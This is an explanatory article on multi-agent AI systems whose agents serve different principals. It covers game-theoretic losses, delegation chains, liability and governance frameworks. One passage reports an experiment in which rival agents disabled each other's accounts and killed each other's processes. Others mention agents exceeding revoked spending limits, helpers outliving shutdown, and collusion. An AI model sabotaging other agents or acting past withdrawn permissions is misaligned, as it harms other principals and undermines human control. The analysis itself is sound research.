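# Many AI Agents, Separate Goals and No Central Coordination: How Unintended Collective Outcomes Arise

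## What these systems are and what counts as an unintended collective outcome

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that can affect one another. In many such systems, one company sets up all the agents to do a common job. In others, nobody directs the whole, and each agent works for a different person or organisation towards a goal that takes no account of the other agents. For example, two retailers may each have an agent that sets prices on the same marketplace, or two engineers may each run a coding agent in the same repository, where a project's code is stored. The resulting prices or code depend on the agents' combined actions and can be something none of the owners asked for. Economists have studied such outcomes among people and firms since the eighteenth century. Computer scientists took up multi-agent systems in the 1980s, and the spread of agents built on large language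 models has renewed their interest.

### Agents, principals and objectives

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps towards a goal. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model agent as running in a loop in which the model plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. A program that answers one question and stops is not an agent. Several running copies of one design count as several agents, because each has its own context. Here, "goal" and "plan" describe how the system behaves and don't imply that it has understanding or intent.

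The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The goal an agent receives is a local objective if it leaves out the result for the whole system. Global coordination is any process that directs all the agents towards a result someone has chosen for the whole system.

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposal for a coordination protocol, illustrates these terms with an example. Alice and Bob are engineers on one team, and each has an agent with full access to the team's code. Alice's agent starts fixing a bug in two files that handle logins while Bob's agent starts removing duplicated code from those two files and a third. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. The edits may clash openly, or one may silently overwrite the other. The worst case is a merged version that looks plausible but contradicts itself. A single principal could settle any such clash between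 its own agents, but Alice and Bob have no such fallback. They presumably share a manager, but a manager who hears of the problem a day later has not directed the agents, so there is no global coordination while they edit the files.

### Three ways to put agents together

The most familiar arrangement is a team under one orchestrating agent. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a research system of this type, which splits a question into tasks for subagents. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "orchestration" for the global structure that determines which agents interact, how information flows between them and how they make decisions. Companies like this hierarchy because, as *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) notes, it keeps responsibility in one place and makes oversight manageable. However, if the orchestrator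 fails, the whole team fails.

A team can also consist of equals who share a goal. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents an identical prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and a forum on which to coordinate. A swarm running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (units of text). Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. Much of the difference came from where the agents looked. About half of the swarm's finds lay outside the core directories to which the separate agents were restricted, and within those directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Still, the swarm's agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

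Agents with separate goals and no director behave differently. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents of every model tested came to treat the others as deliberate obstacles. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that killed rival processes in a loop. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

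Anthropic wrote all three instructions in that experiment, so counting principals would not have revealed the conflict. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, offer a test that looks at the objectives themselves. An objective is individual if an agent can pursue it even when it conflicts with the objectives of other agents or with the goal of the system as a whole. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together fail the test. They have different jobs, but the jobs exist only to serve the common product. A profit-seeking agent in a market passes, since it can go on seeking profit whether or not that suits the market's operator. (Lee and colleagues treat this as one of four criteria for a society of agents; the others concern rules, autonomy and scale.)

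Agents can have individual objectives even when their instructions are worded identically. If every trader in a market is told to "maximise your own profit", their goals still conflict, because "your own" refers to a different account for each trader. The test is whether an agent can pursue its goal against the others. The 45 bug-hunters, who also had identical prompts, do not meet it, because a flaw that one of them found counted for all. The three rewriting agents do, because at most one of them could have its language on the server. They meet the test even though most Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, since agents that can pursue their goals against each other may also stop doing so.

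Agents can work by decentralised methods and still share a goal. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems in which an orchestrator posts tasks on a shared message board and agents bid for them. No planner assigns the tasks, but they all belong to one job. Agents with separate goals, in turn, may be subject to many rules. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common: one organisation that governs them all, a set of rules agreed by several organisations, or no central authority at all. A marketplace with strict terms of use belongs to the middle group, and its terms limit what the agents may do without steering them towards a chosen result. The same is true of technical standards. Rival AI companies are drafting common protocols so that their agents can communicate, according to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent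 Agentic Fragmentation* (2026). But as Sifakis argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), protocols give agents a way to communicate and leave open what they should tell one another and why they would.

### Results that come from interaction

An unintended collective outcome is a result of the agents' interaction that no principal or designer asked for. This excludes price fixing between rival companies' agents if a company ordered it. It also excludes one agent deleting a database by mistake, because the fault is in that agent, not in the agents' interaction.

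The philosopher Bedau calls a property that belongs to the whole in this way weakly emergent if one can derive it from the facts about the parts, but only by simulating them step by step. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad made a bolder claim, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, that even complete knowledge of the parts in isolation, or in other combinations, would not allow anyone to deduce how the whole behaves. Nothing known about AI agents calls for Broad's version. Given full records of what every agent received and did, an investigator could in principle trace how the tangle in Alice's and Bob's code came about. Bedau's definition is, if anything, too strict for small cases, which one can work out on paper without a simulation. For agents, the looser idea that the result follows from the parts, but only through their interaction, is enough.

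Running an agent alone can show whether a failure comes from that agent or from its interaction with others. Anthropic did something close to this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents held favoured the worse option, while the facts that would have reversed the decision were divided among them. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. For most models, a majority chose the better option in only 17–36% of groups, compared with about 85% for groups of Mythos 5 agents. The models could evidently weigh the evidence, but the groups lost some of it in passing it between agents.

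Comparing solo and group runs does not always give a clear answer. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of teams made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents repaired few of the errors. Running the planner alone would expose its mistake, but not the other agents' failure to catch it. Some weaknesses also appear only when an agent interacts with others, such as a tendency to believe every message it receives. Testing one agent among scripted partners can reveal these weaknesses. Anthropic did this with an agent that relied on four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, the share of correct route choices fell to 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. Because the scouts followed a script, the difference had to come from the agent receiving their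 reports.

### A game with two agents

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives an exact way to distinguish bad results from bad agents. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Suppose that two agents, A and B, work for different companies and send requests to the same booking server. Each can hold back, sending a request only when it needs an answer, or flood the server with repeated requests to get in first. The table lists the payoff to A's principal first, then the payoff to B's.

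| | B holds back | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A floods** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents hold back, each gets 2, but either could raise its payoff to 3 by flooding alone, so the arrangement is not stable. If only B floods, A gets 0 and could get 1 by flooding too. The same is true for B if only A floods. If both flood, each gets 1, and an agent that held back on its own would drop to 0, so neither can do better by changing only its own choice. A set of choices with that property is a Nash equilibrium, and this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, has only one.

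Social welfare is a single number that combines the payoffs of all players, such as their sum. The sum is 4 when both agents hold back, 3 when one floods and 2 when both do, so the agents end up in the cell with the lowest social welfare. The reason is an externality, a cost or benefit that one agent's action places on others and that its own objective leaves out. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by flooding and B loses 2, but A's objective includes only the gain.

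Neither agent has made a mistake. Against a partner scripted to hold back, A floods and earns 3, the best score in the table. A more skilled agent would only learn to flood sooner, but a different objective would change the outcome. If each agent aimed to maximize the sum of the payoffs, holding back would be worth 4 rather than 3 against a partner that held back, and 3 rather than 2 against one that flooded. Two equal agents with this shared goal would therefore both hold back and reach the highest total without a director.

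Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate, as when two agents that want the same job done both start on the same half of it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call this miscoordination, and use conflict for agents that fail to cooperate because their goals differ. They add collusion, where agents cooperate but the public would rather they competed. Whether collusion looks like a bad outcome depends on who counts as a player. If two sellers both keep prices high, a payoff table that leaves out their customers shows only the sellers' gains.

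The table also describes a single encounter in which the agents make no agreements. Repeated play and communication can make cooperation worthwhile, but they do not guarantee it. When Anthropic had agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and let them communicate, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

### Unplanned results that turn out well

Unintended outcomes can be beneficial. Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), described a merchant who "intends only his own gain" but adds to society's income. Friedrich Hayek explained part of the mechanism in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why it has become scarce. They adjust without a central planner, who could not have gathered everything they know about their own workshops.

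Like the two agents at the booking server, the manufacturers have separate goals and no director, but they also have a price. A buyer who takes more tin leaves less for everyone else and pays for it, whereas an agent that floods the server is not charged for the delay it causes. Smith did not think that self-interest always served the public. He remarked that people of the same trade seldom meet without ending up in some scheme to raise prices.

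### How often agents of different owners meet

So far, agents with different owners mostly interact by accident. Reid and colleagues spoke to online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. But different employees' agents may still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

This probably happens most in code. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed 22,854 popular and active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub on 16 October 2026 and analysed 5,998 sets of instructions for coding agents, roughly one for every four projects. Maintainers who write these files expect agents to work on their code, but the files do not record how often two agents work on the same part of it.

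The largest deliberate gathering of AI agents is Moltbook, a social network on which they post, comment and vote. It opened on 28 January 2026 and had more than a million registered agents within a week, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026). It is unclear how many of them acted on their own. Lee and colleagues point out that the public posts do not show how far users steered their agents, or whether the agents had stable goals of their own.

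## Who delegates to whom, and who answers for the result

When several people's agents interact, it is often hard to tell whose instructions produced the result. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify delegation by how many humans hand over a task and how many AI systems receive it, always giving the number of humans first. The table illustrates their four types with medical clinics.

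| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | Single/single: a doctor has one agent order supplies | Single/multi: the doctor runs separate agents for supplies, appointments and billing |
| **Several human stakeholders** | Multi/single: three clinics share one agent that allots time on a scanner | Multi/multi: each clinic sends its own agent to buy the same scarce vaccine |

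Successful delegation depends on three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey what it should do, whether through code, training data or a typed request. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when the other two have failed, for instance by shutting the system down. Shutting a system down is arguably an instruction too, but Critch and Krueger treat it separately because it has to override all the others.

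A doctor with one agent can read its records, change its instructions, or switch the agent off. This control weakens as the number of agents grows. A clinic bidding for vaccine cannot inspect or instruct other clinics' agents, and if it switches off its own, the others keep bidding. Some machines already have no owner who could turn them off, and Critch and Krueger give the internet as an example.

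### The multiplicity thesis

Much of the research on catastrophic AI risks before 2020 dealt with one human and one system. Critch and Krueger argued that this situation would not last, because a powerful system would come to have several stakeholders. If a company builds a powerful system that does what the company wants, outsiders will want a share of the control because the system could affect them. The creators may also disagree about what to do with the system once it exists, although they agreed while it was only a plan, perhaps without expecting it to work.

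Meanwhile, the company can make money by selling copies, and other research groups that have seen what the system can do have intellectual and commercial reasons to build their own. Once buyers and rivals also have systems, the result is multi/multi delegation. According to the multiplicity thesis, soon after one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful system, others will probably have incentives to share control of it or to replicate it.

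The thesis is about incentives, so it allows for exceptions, such as an owner who keeps a system secret. But recent agent software has spread much as the thesis would suggest. OpenClaw, a free framework for agents that run errands on the web, came out in January 2026. By August, Reid and colleagues could also cite Hermes, another open-source agent released in March, and Scout, which Microsoft built on OpenClaw's technology. The type of delegation depends on who gives the copies their goals. A thousand copies that one company runs on one job are still single/multi delegation, while two copies working for rival clinics are multi/multi.

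Progress on single/single delegation can therefore do harm as well as good. Learning how to make an agent follow one person's wishes helps researchers who study larger groups. But if companies release such agents to many customers before anyone understands how the agents affect one another, errors are likely because the designers will not have allowed for those interactions.

How serious this is depends on how well people can coordinate once the agents are in use. On an optimistic view, treaties, contracts and standards bodies will be enough. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned the production of CFCs 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. They also cite the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no formal hierarchy and sets internet standards by "rough consensus and running code".

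The pessimistic view draws on two historical examples. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in US share prices, and in the First World War, military tactics lagged behind the machine gun and mustard gas. If, ten years from now, half of humanity could think a thousand times faster than today, science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but pollution and attempts to seize power could also develop too fast for anyone to respond.

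The optimistic examples are weaker than they look. The engineers who set internet standards faced fairly little conflict, because a company that ignores the standards mainly hurts itself when its machines cannot connect. CFC producers did have something to lose, and agreement took 14 years. The flash crash, by contrast, lasted less than an hour. Human institutions may be able to settle the conflicts that agents create, but perhaps not as fast as they arise. Critch and Krueger do not predict which view will prove right. They recommend working on multi/multi delegation before society urgently needs the solutions.

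### Problems with counting

The number of stakeholders is not always obvious. Critch and Krueger count an institution as one stakeholder if it is so well organised that an AI system could treat it as a single person, but they leave open how to judge this. Reid and colleagues count any division or team with its own governing authority as an organisation.

The number of stakeholders can depend on why we are counting them. Alice and Bob, whose agents edited the same login files, work for one company. For legal liability, they count as one stakeholder, because a customer harmed by the tangled code would sue the company regardless of which engineer had asked for what. But they were two stakeholders while the agents were editing, because nobody was there to choose between their instructions.

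Systems are also hard to count. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. A user who asks Anthropic's research system a question deals with one system, while an engineer debugging it deals with an orchestrator and its subagents. Both descriptions are correct, but the choice between them affects what it means to call a group of agents "aligned" with human wishes. It could mean that each agent serves its own principal, or that the combined result serves all the principals. The agents at the booking server were aligned only in the first sense, since each served its own company but the combined result was bad for both companies.

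One could also read the grid as a combination of two familiar problems. With several people, someone has to combine different preferences into one decision, a problem studied in social choice theory. With several AI systems, game theory also applies. Single/single delegation would then involve neither problem, and multi/multi delegation would involve both.

This is a useful first approximation, but the problems overlap. The three clinics that share a scanner agent face a problem of social choice, but each has a reason to exaggerate how urgent its patients are, which makes it a game as well. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule that always picks a single winner will sometimes reward a voter for misstating their preferences, if three or more options can win and no one voter decides everything. Clinics that bid through separate agents need to merge their preferences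 only if they want to agree on rules or judge the outcome. Neither theory addresses whether anyone can switch an agent off.

### When agents delegate to other agents

The grid also does not show who instructs whom. A doctor with three agents might instruct each directly, or instruct one that passes work to a second, which passes part of it to a third. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that each delegation in such a chain must include more than a description of the task. The receiving agent needs authority, meaning permission to use the money, data or tools the task requires. It must be clear who is responsible for doing the work, who is accountable for the outcome, where the limits of each role lie, and what the request is meant to achieve. Both sides need some basis for trusting each other. People can also receive delegated tasks, as when ride-hailing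 software assigns trips to drivers.

Intent is easily lost when one agent passes a request to another. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights near a conference venue. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary in plain text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form with a field for the departure airport, the booking agent would have found the field empty and asked.

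Even a form may not prevent misunderstandings between agents from different companies. In another of their examples, a buyer's agent enters a coffee order with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer wants 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such misunderstandings to spread further as chains grow longer. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. Current models have a wide zone because they comply with almost any request that their safety training and system instructions do not rule out. If agent A gives agent B a slightly wrong request, B will probably pass the error on to agent C. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore like agents to query requests that are permissible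 but ambiguous. But people who receive too many queries start approving them without reading them, so agents should interrupt only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

An agent that lacks a permission may also ask an agent that has it to act on its behalf, and the second agent may comply because it assumes the request was approved. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. To limit the damage, each agent should delegate only the permissions that the subtask needs.

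Permissions can also change during the work. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer who authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, notices during several days of negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer cannot cancel the deal alone and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Shutting down an agent can cause a similar problem if the helpers it launched keep running.

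Accountability is harder to pass along because the parties often cannot see one another. If A delegates to B and B to C, A's owner usually has no contract with C's owner and may not know that C exists, since B's owner may prefer to hide its supplier. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should check C's work and send A a signed report, while A checks that B is competent to inspect it. Liability would follow the contracts. If C's mistake costs A's owner money, A's owner would claim from B's owner, who could not avoid liability by blaming C but could claim from C's owner.

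In a long chain, the person at the top cannot realistically audit the agents at the bottom. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either assume full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. In practice, the agent's owner or an insurer would have to pay, since an agent has only the money someone gives it. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame. They have not tested any of these mechanisms, and they acknowledge that competition discourages their use, because an agent that skips checks can be cheaper and faster than one that performs them.

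### One harm and four firms

Suppose a clinic's agent orders a medicine that spoils if it spends more than 12 hours outside a fridge. That agent hires a broker's agent, which hires a courier's agent, which books overnight storage through a depot's agent. No human chose this combination of firms. Each agent passes on the same limit of 12 hours unrefrigerated. The medicine spends 8 hours in the van and 8 hours on a shelf at the depot, 16 in all, and a patient who takes it falls seriously ill. The clinic meant 12 hours in total, but the courier's and depot's agents each applied the limit to their own part of the journey.

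Srinivasan, a law student writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* website in 2026, argues that current liability rules fit such chains badly. The rules were designed for a developer who builds a system, a deployer who puts it to use and a user who directs it.

To win a negligence claim, the patient has to show that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the illness. The courier and the depot can each reply that its 8 hours were within the 12-hour limit. The broker passed on the clinic's words exactly, and the clinic stated the right limit. A careful firm might have asked how long the parcel had already been out of the fridge. But the patient, who doesn't know what the agents told one another, would have to prove that the firm should have foreseen the problem.

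Employers answer for wrongs their employees commit at work, and a court might extend this rule to AI agents. Srinivasan objects that the rule requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, which nobody did once the agents began choosing one another. The objection seems too strong for the clinic's own agent, because employers can be liable for acts they never approved if the acts fall within the job. It has more force further down the chain, because the courier and the depot resemble independent contractors, and businesses generally aren't liable for a contractor's negligence.

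Product liability is similarly hard to assign. Courts distinguish between a firm that makes a component and one that assembles the finished product, but here agents did the assembling during the job, and their developers never specified the parts.

When several wrongdoers cause a single injury, courts in many places let the victim collect the full amount from any of them. The patient would then not have to work out each firm's share, but would still have to show that the firm being sued was at fault. To divide the damages among the firms, a court would need to know what each one contributed to the injury, and Srinivasan points out that most multi-agent systems do not keep the records needed to determine this.

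The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use one in their work. Each of the four firms deploys its own agent, and each agent has a provider. But the combination of agents, which existed for a single delivery, has no provider, and the clinic may not know which other agents were working on its behalf. The Act is also mainly a safety law. A firm that breaches its duties may have to pay a fine, but the Act does not determine who compensates the patient.

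### What records would add

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry at every handoff, stating which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity. With such a log, the patient could establish that all four firms took part, and probably how long each carrier had the medicine. But the log might not explain the mistake, since the same correct sentence appears at every step. To explain it, the firms would also have to record what each agent took its instructions to mean, which Reid and colleagues call interpretation logging. An entry by the depot's agent such as "12 hours allowed from arrival" would reveal the misunderstanding.

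The firms would also need to be able to combine their records. For this, Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system that links every agent to a principal, a common log that makes tampering detectable, and a signature from each firm on its own entries. A signature commits the firm to what it recorded, though it does not prove that the entry is true. Parts of this already exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank each recognise that an agent made a purchase.

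Sometimes there is no decisive mistake for the records to show. Reid and colleagues note that harm can come from many individually reasonable actions, in which case one can attribute it only to the participating agents together. Someone still has to decide who pays, and Srinivasan lists three options for legislators:

- **Joint and several liability.** Each liable firm owes the full amount. The patient gets paid as long as one of them is solvent, but a rich firm may have to cover the others' mistakes.
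- **Proportional fault.** Each firm pays for its own share. This is fairer to the firms, but the patient loses out if one of them is bankrupt.
- **A presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer.** That developer bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. This suits a team with one orchestrator better than the clinic's chain, in which three agents each hired the next.

### The Australian framework

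Organisations can also act before anything goes wrong, and the framework that Reid and colleagues published on 10 August 2026 identifies who is in a position to do so for each risk. This depends on how much governance the agents have in common. The framework, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not commit the government to any policy.

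An organisation that runs all the agents can set their permissions, keep a full log and name a person who answers for each one. When several organisations share a set of rules, each governs its own agents but cannot inspect the others' or reverse a deal alone. They need an agreement about terms and a platform that enforces it. If the clinic and the three other firms had traded on such a platform, its rules could have defined the 12 hours as a total, and its order form could have included a running count. The platform could also impose a waiting period before deals become final, so that people have time to step in.

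Without a common authority, nobody can impose such a definition. An organisation can confine its agent to narrow tasks and treat every other agent as untrustworthy, or join voluntary schemes for identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues consider these schemes immature. The technical standards for identity exist, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents.

Organisations can also misjudge which situation they are in. A company that designs a service agent for human customers may assume it governs every agent involved. That assumption becomes false as soon as one customer sends an agent in their place.

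The framework is deliberately limited. It offers a range of controls without prescribing any, does not analyse encounters between agents that belong to private individuals, and leaves lawyers to work out how existing legal doctrine applies to agents.

### Can existing law hold the deployer liable?

One reply to Srinivasan is that the patient can sue the clinic without working out who in the chain was at fault, because the clinic chose to use an agent and supplied the medicine. The clinic can then claim from the broker under their contract, and the broker from the courier, much as Tomašev and colleagues envisage. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan complains that the law does not specify which of several interacting companies loses this defence, but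 its wording seems broad enough to cover all of them.

For a case like the clinic's, this reply is fairly convincing. The patient knows whom to sue, and the clinic has a reason to choose its partners carefully and demand good records from them. However, AB 316 only removes a defence. The patient still has to prove the case, which in a negligence claim includes showing the clinic was careless. A clinic that hired a reputable broker and stated the right limit might win. And if the clinic loses, its claims against firms further down the chain are worth little when the firm at fault is bankrupt, abroad or impossible to identify.

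The reply works less well when no single firm stands between the agents and the people they harm. If thousands of agents together exhaust a shared resource, the victims may have no contract with any of the owners, and each owner's contribution may be tiny. Critch and Krueger describe a similar problem among developers. One group releases a system that lacks a key ability, another publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the system finds the algorithm and becomes dangerous, so neither group is solely responsible. Critch and Krueger also leave open whether a system that builds a second system causes the harm the second one does.

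There may sometimes be no deployer left to sue. Reid and colleagues consider agents that outlive their principal and agents set up to act on their own behalf. Current law requires a person or company that has obligations and can be made to pay, and an agent without a principal meets neither condition. Reid and colleagues leave it to legislators and legal scholars to decide whether such agents should themselves count as legal persons.

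## Why agents that serve their own principals well can leave all principals worse off

Agents can do exactly what their principals want and still leave all of them worse off, as the two agents at the booking server did. In the clinic example, by contrast, the patient fell ill because the agents lost part of what the clinic meant. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, worked out how large losses can be when agents serve their principals faithfully. They distinguish problems of control, where an agent fails to act as its principal would like, from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together.

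### Two sets of payoffs for the same choices

A delegation game pairs each principal with one agent. Only the agents act, but each combination of their actions gives every agent a payoff and every principal a separate one. An agent's payoff measures how well the outcome meets the agent's goals, and does not imply that the agent has any wellbeing.

In Sourbut and colleagues' example, two self-driving cars each carry a passenger and choose between a motorway (A) and a beachfront road (B). A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront. If both cars choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. These are the cars' payoffs, with car 1's first:

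| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Car 1 always scores more on the motorway than on the beachfront. It gets 3 rather than 2 if car 2 takes the motorway, and 6 rather than 0 if car 2 takes the beachfront. The same is true of car 2, so the only Nash equilibrium has both cars on the motorway, with an average payoff of 3. If they took different roads, the average would be 4. The difference of 1 is the welfare regret, the gap between the best attainable social welfare and the social welfare that results from the agents' choices.

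On a single trip, splitting up would leave the car on the beachfront worse off, with 2 instead of 3. But if the cars took turns on the beachfront, each would get 8 over two trips instead of 6.

The passengers have payoffs of their own:

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

The first passenger likes the scenic beachfront road, but car 1's payoffs do not reflect this. The passengers do best, with an average of 5, when car 1 takes the beachfront and car 2 the motorway. If the cars swap roads, the cars' average stays at 4 but the passengers' average drops to 3. If both cars take the motorway, the passengers' average falls to 2.5, partly because of congestion and partly because car 1 has the wrong preferences.

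### Four measures

To separate such causes, Sourbut and colleagues define four measures that run from 0 to 1. Any combination of values is possible, so a high score on one does not constrain the others.

Individual alignment is the similarity between an agent's preferences and its principal's. Raw payoffs are a poor guide to this, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by ten, or adding five to each, would not change any of its choices. Each list of payoffs therefore has to go onto a common scale, by subtracting a central value and dividing by the size of what is left. If d is the distance between the two rescaled lists, then:

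individual alignment = 1 − d/2

Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. For the cars, one can take the midpoint of the payoffs as the central value and the largest entry as the size. Car 2's rescaled payoffs then differ from its passenger's by at most 1/3, which gives an alignment of 5/6. Car 1's differ by up to 4/3, so its alignment is only 1/3. (Using the largest difference keeps the arithmetic simple. The general theory needs a measure such as straight-line distance, under which only exactly opposite preferences score 0.)

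Individual capability is how well an agent pursues its own goal, given what the others do:

individual capability = (actual payoff − worst available) / (best available − worst available)

If car 2 is on the motorway, car 1 can get 3 or 2. It scores 1 for choosing the motorway, 0 for choosing the beachfront and 1/2 for tossing a coin.

Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's total payoff. If dᵢ is the distance between agent i's rescaled payoffs and those of the imaginary agent, and mᵢ is the strength of agent i's preferences (the size used in the rescaling), then:

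collective alignment = 1 − (Σ mᵢdᵢ) / (Σ mᵢ)

Both cars are at a distance of 2/3, so their collective alignment is 1/3. They compete for the motorway, but both would rather avoid congestion.

Collective capability is how far the agents overcome the pull of their separate interests. Let W be the best attainable average payoff and N the average at the worst Nash equilibrium, a comparison that also underlies the price of anarchy. Agents that make mistakes might settle on something worse than N, so let L be the lowest average that agents of their individual capability could settle on. Their collective capability is C if they can be relied on to reach at least:

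L + C × (W − N)

For two cars that make no mistakes, L and N are both 3 and W is 4. With a collective capability of 0.5, they would reach an average of at least 3.5. The measure is the same whether they do this by communicating, making binding commitments or following a norm.

L is a worst case, so less capable agents can never raise it. But their mistakes sometimes help in practice. For example, if car 1 always takes the motorway and car 2 takes the beachfront by mistake three times in ten, the average rises from 3 to 3.3.

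### Perfect agents and a bad result

Sourbut and colleagues' Lemma 2 states that principals can lose almost as much as it is possible to lose even when their agents are perfectly aligned with them and never make a mistake. This holds with only two agents, two actions each and a single equilibrium.

The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma, the type of game that the agents at the booking server played. In that example, payoffs ranged from 0 to 3, and each principal got 1 instead of 2, a loss of a third of the range. Now suppose that each principal gets 99 if both agents hold back and 1 if both flood the server, and that if only one agent floods, its principal gets 100 and the other gets 0. Flooding still gets an agent's principal 1 more whatever the other agent does, so both agents flood, and each principal gets 1 instead of 99, a loss of 98% of the range. Shrinking the advantage of flooding brings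 the loss as close to 100% as one likes, provided that flooding remains better whatever the other agent does.

The lemma proves that such games exist but doesn't show that they are common. It does rule out any guarantee that agents will collectively serve their principals well if each serves its own principal faultlessly.

Giving the agents more similar goals does not always help either. Lemma 4 relies on the traveller's dilemma, a game that the economist Kaushik Basu devised in 1994. An airline loses two identical suitcases, and each owner's agent claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays each owner that amount. If they differ, it pays both owners the lower claim, plus $2 for the owner whose agent claimed less and minus $2 for the other. If both agents claim $100, each owner gets $100. But if one agent claims $99 instead, its owner gets $101.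 The other agent then does better by claiming $98, and so on down to $2. The only equilibrium is for both agents to claim $2.

The two owners' payments never differ by more than $4, so the agents have almost the same goal. As the range of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1, but the share of the payoff range that the owners lose approaches 100%.

Small mistakes can also do more damage in a group. A lone agent that misses 1% of the available gain loses only that 1%. But Lemma 5 describes games where the only equilibrium gives both agents their best possible payoff, yet slightly imperfect agents can still settle near the worst result. Once both agents have chosen badly, neither can gain much by responding well to the other, so a nearly perfect response earns almost nothing. Many games are less vulnerable to small mistakes, particularly those where slightly imperfect play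 always stays close to a true equilibrium.

### A limit on what the principals lose

Theorem 1 combines the measures into an upper limit on the principals' welfare regret:

principals' regret ≤ (4K/n) × Σ sᵢ(1 − Aᵢ) + r × [(N − L) + (1 − C)(W − N)] + R

Here n is the number of principals, Aᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, and sᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences. K depends on how one measures distance, and r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'.

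The sum at the start covers agents whose goals differ from their principals' goals. N − L is the loss from individual mistakes, and (1 − C)(W − N) is the loss from failing to cooperate. R corrects for cases where the agents' payoffs give some principals too much weight.

If the passengers had exactly the same payoffs as their cars and the cars made no mistakes, every term in the limit except (1 − C)(4 − 3) would be zero. With no ability to cooperate (C = 0), the limit is 1, which is exactly the regret when both cars take the motorway.

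The proof replaces each principal's payoffs with those of its agent, which introduces an error limited by the misalignment between them. The definition of collective capability limits the remaining term, the agents' own regret, so the cooperation term follows almost directly from the definition. The cooperation term quantifies the loss from poor cooperation but does not explain how to improve cooperation.

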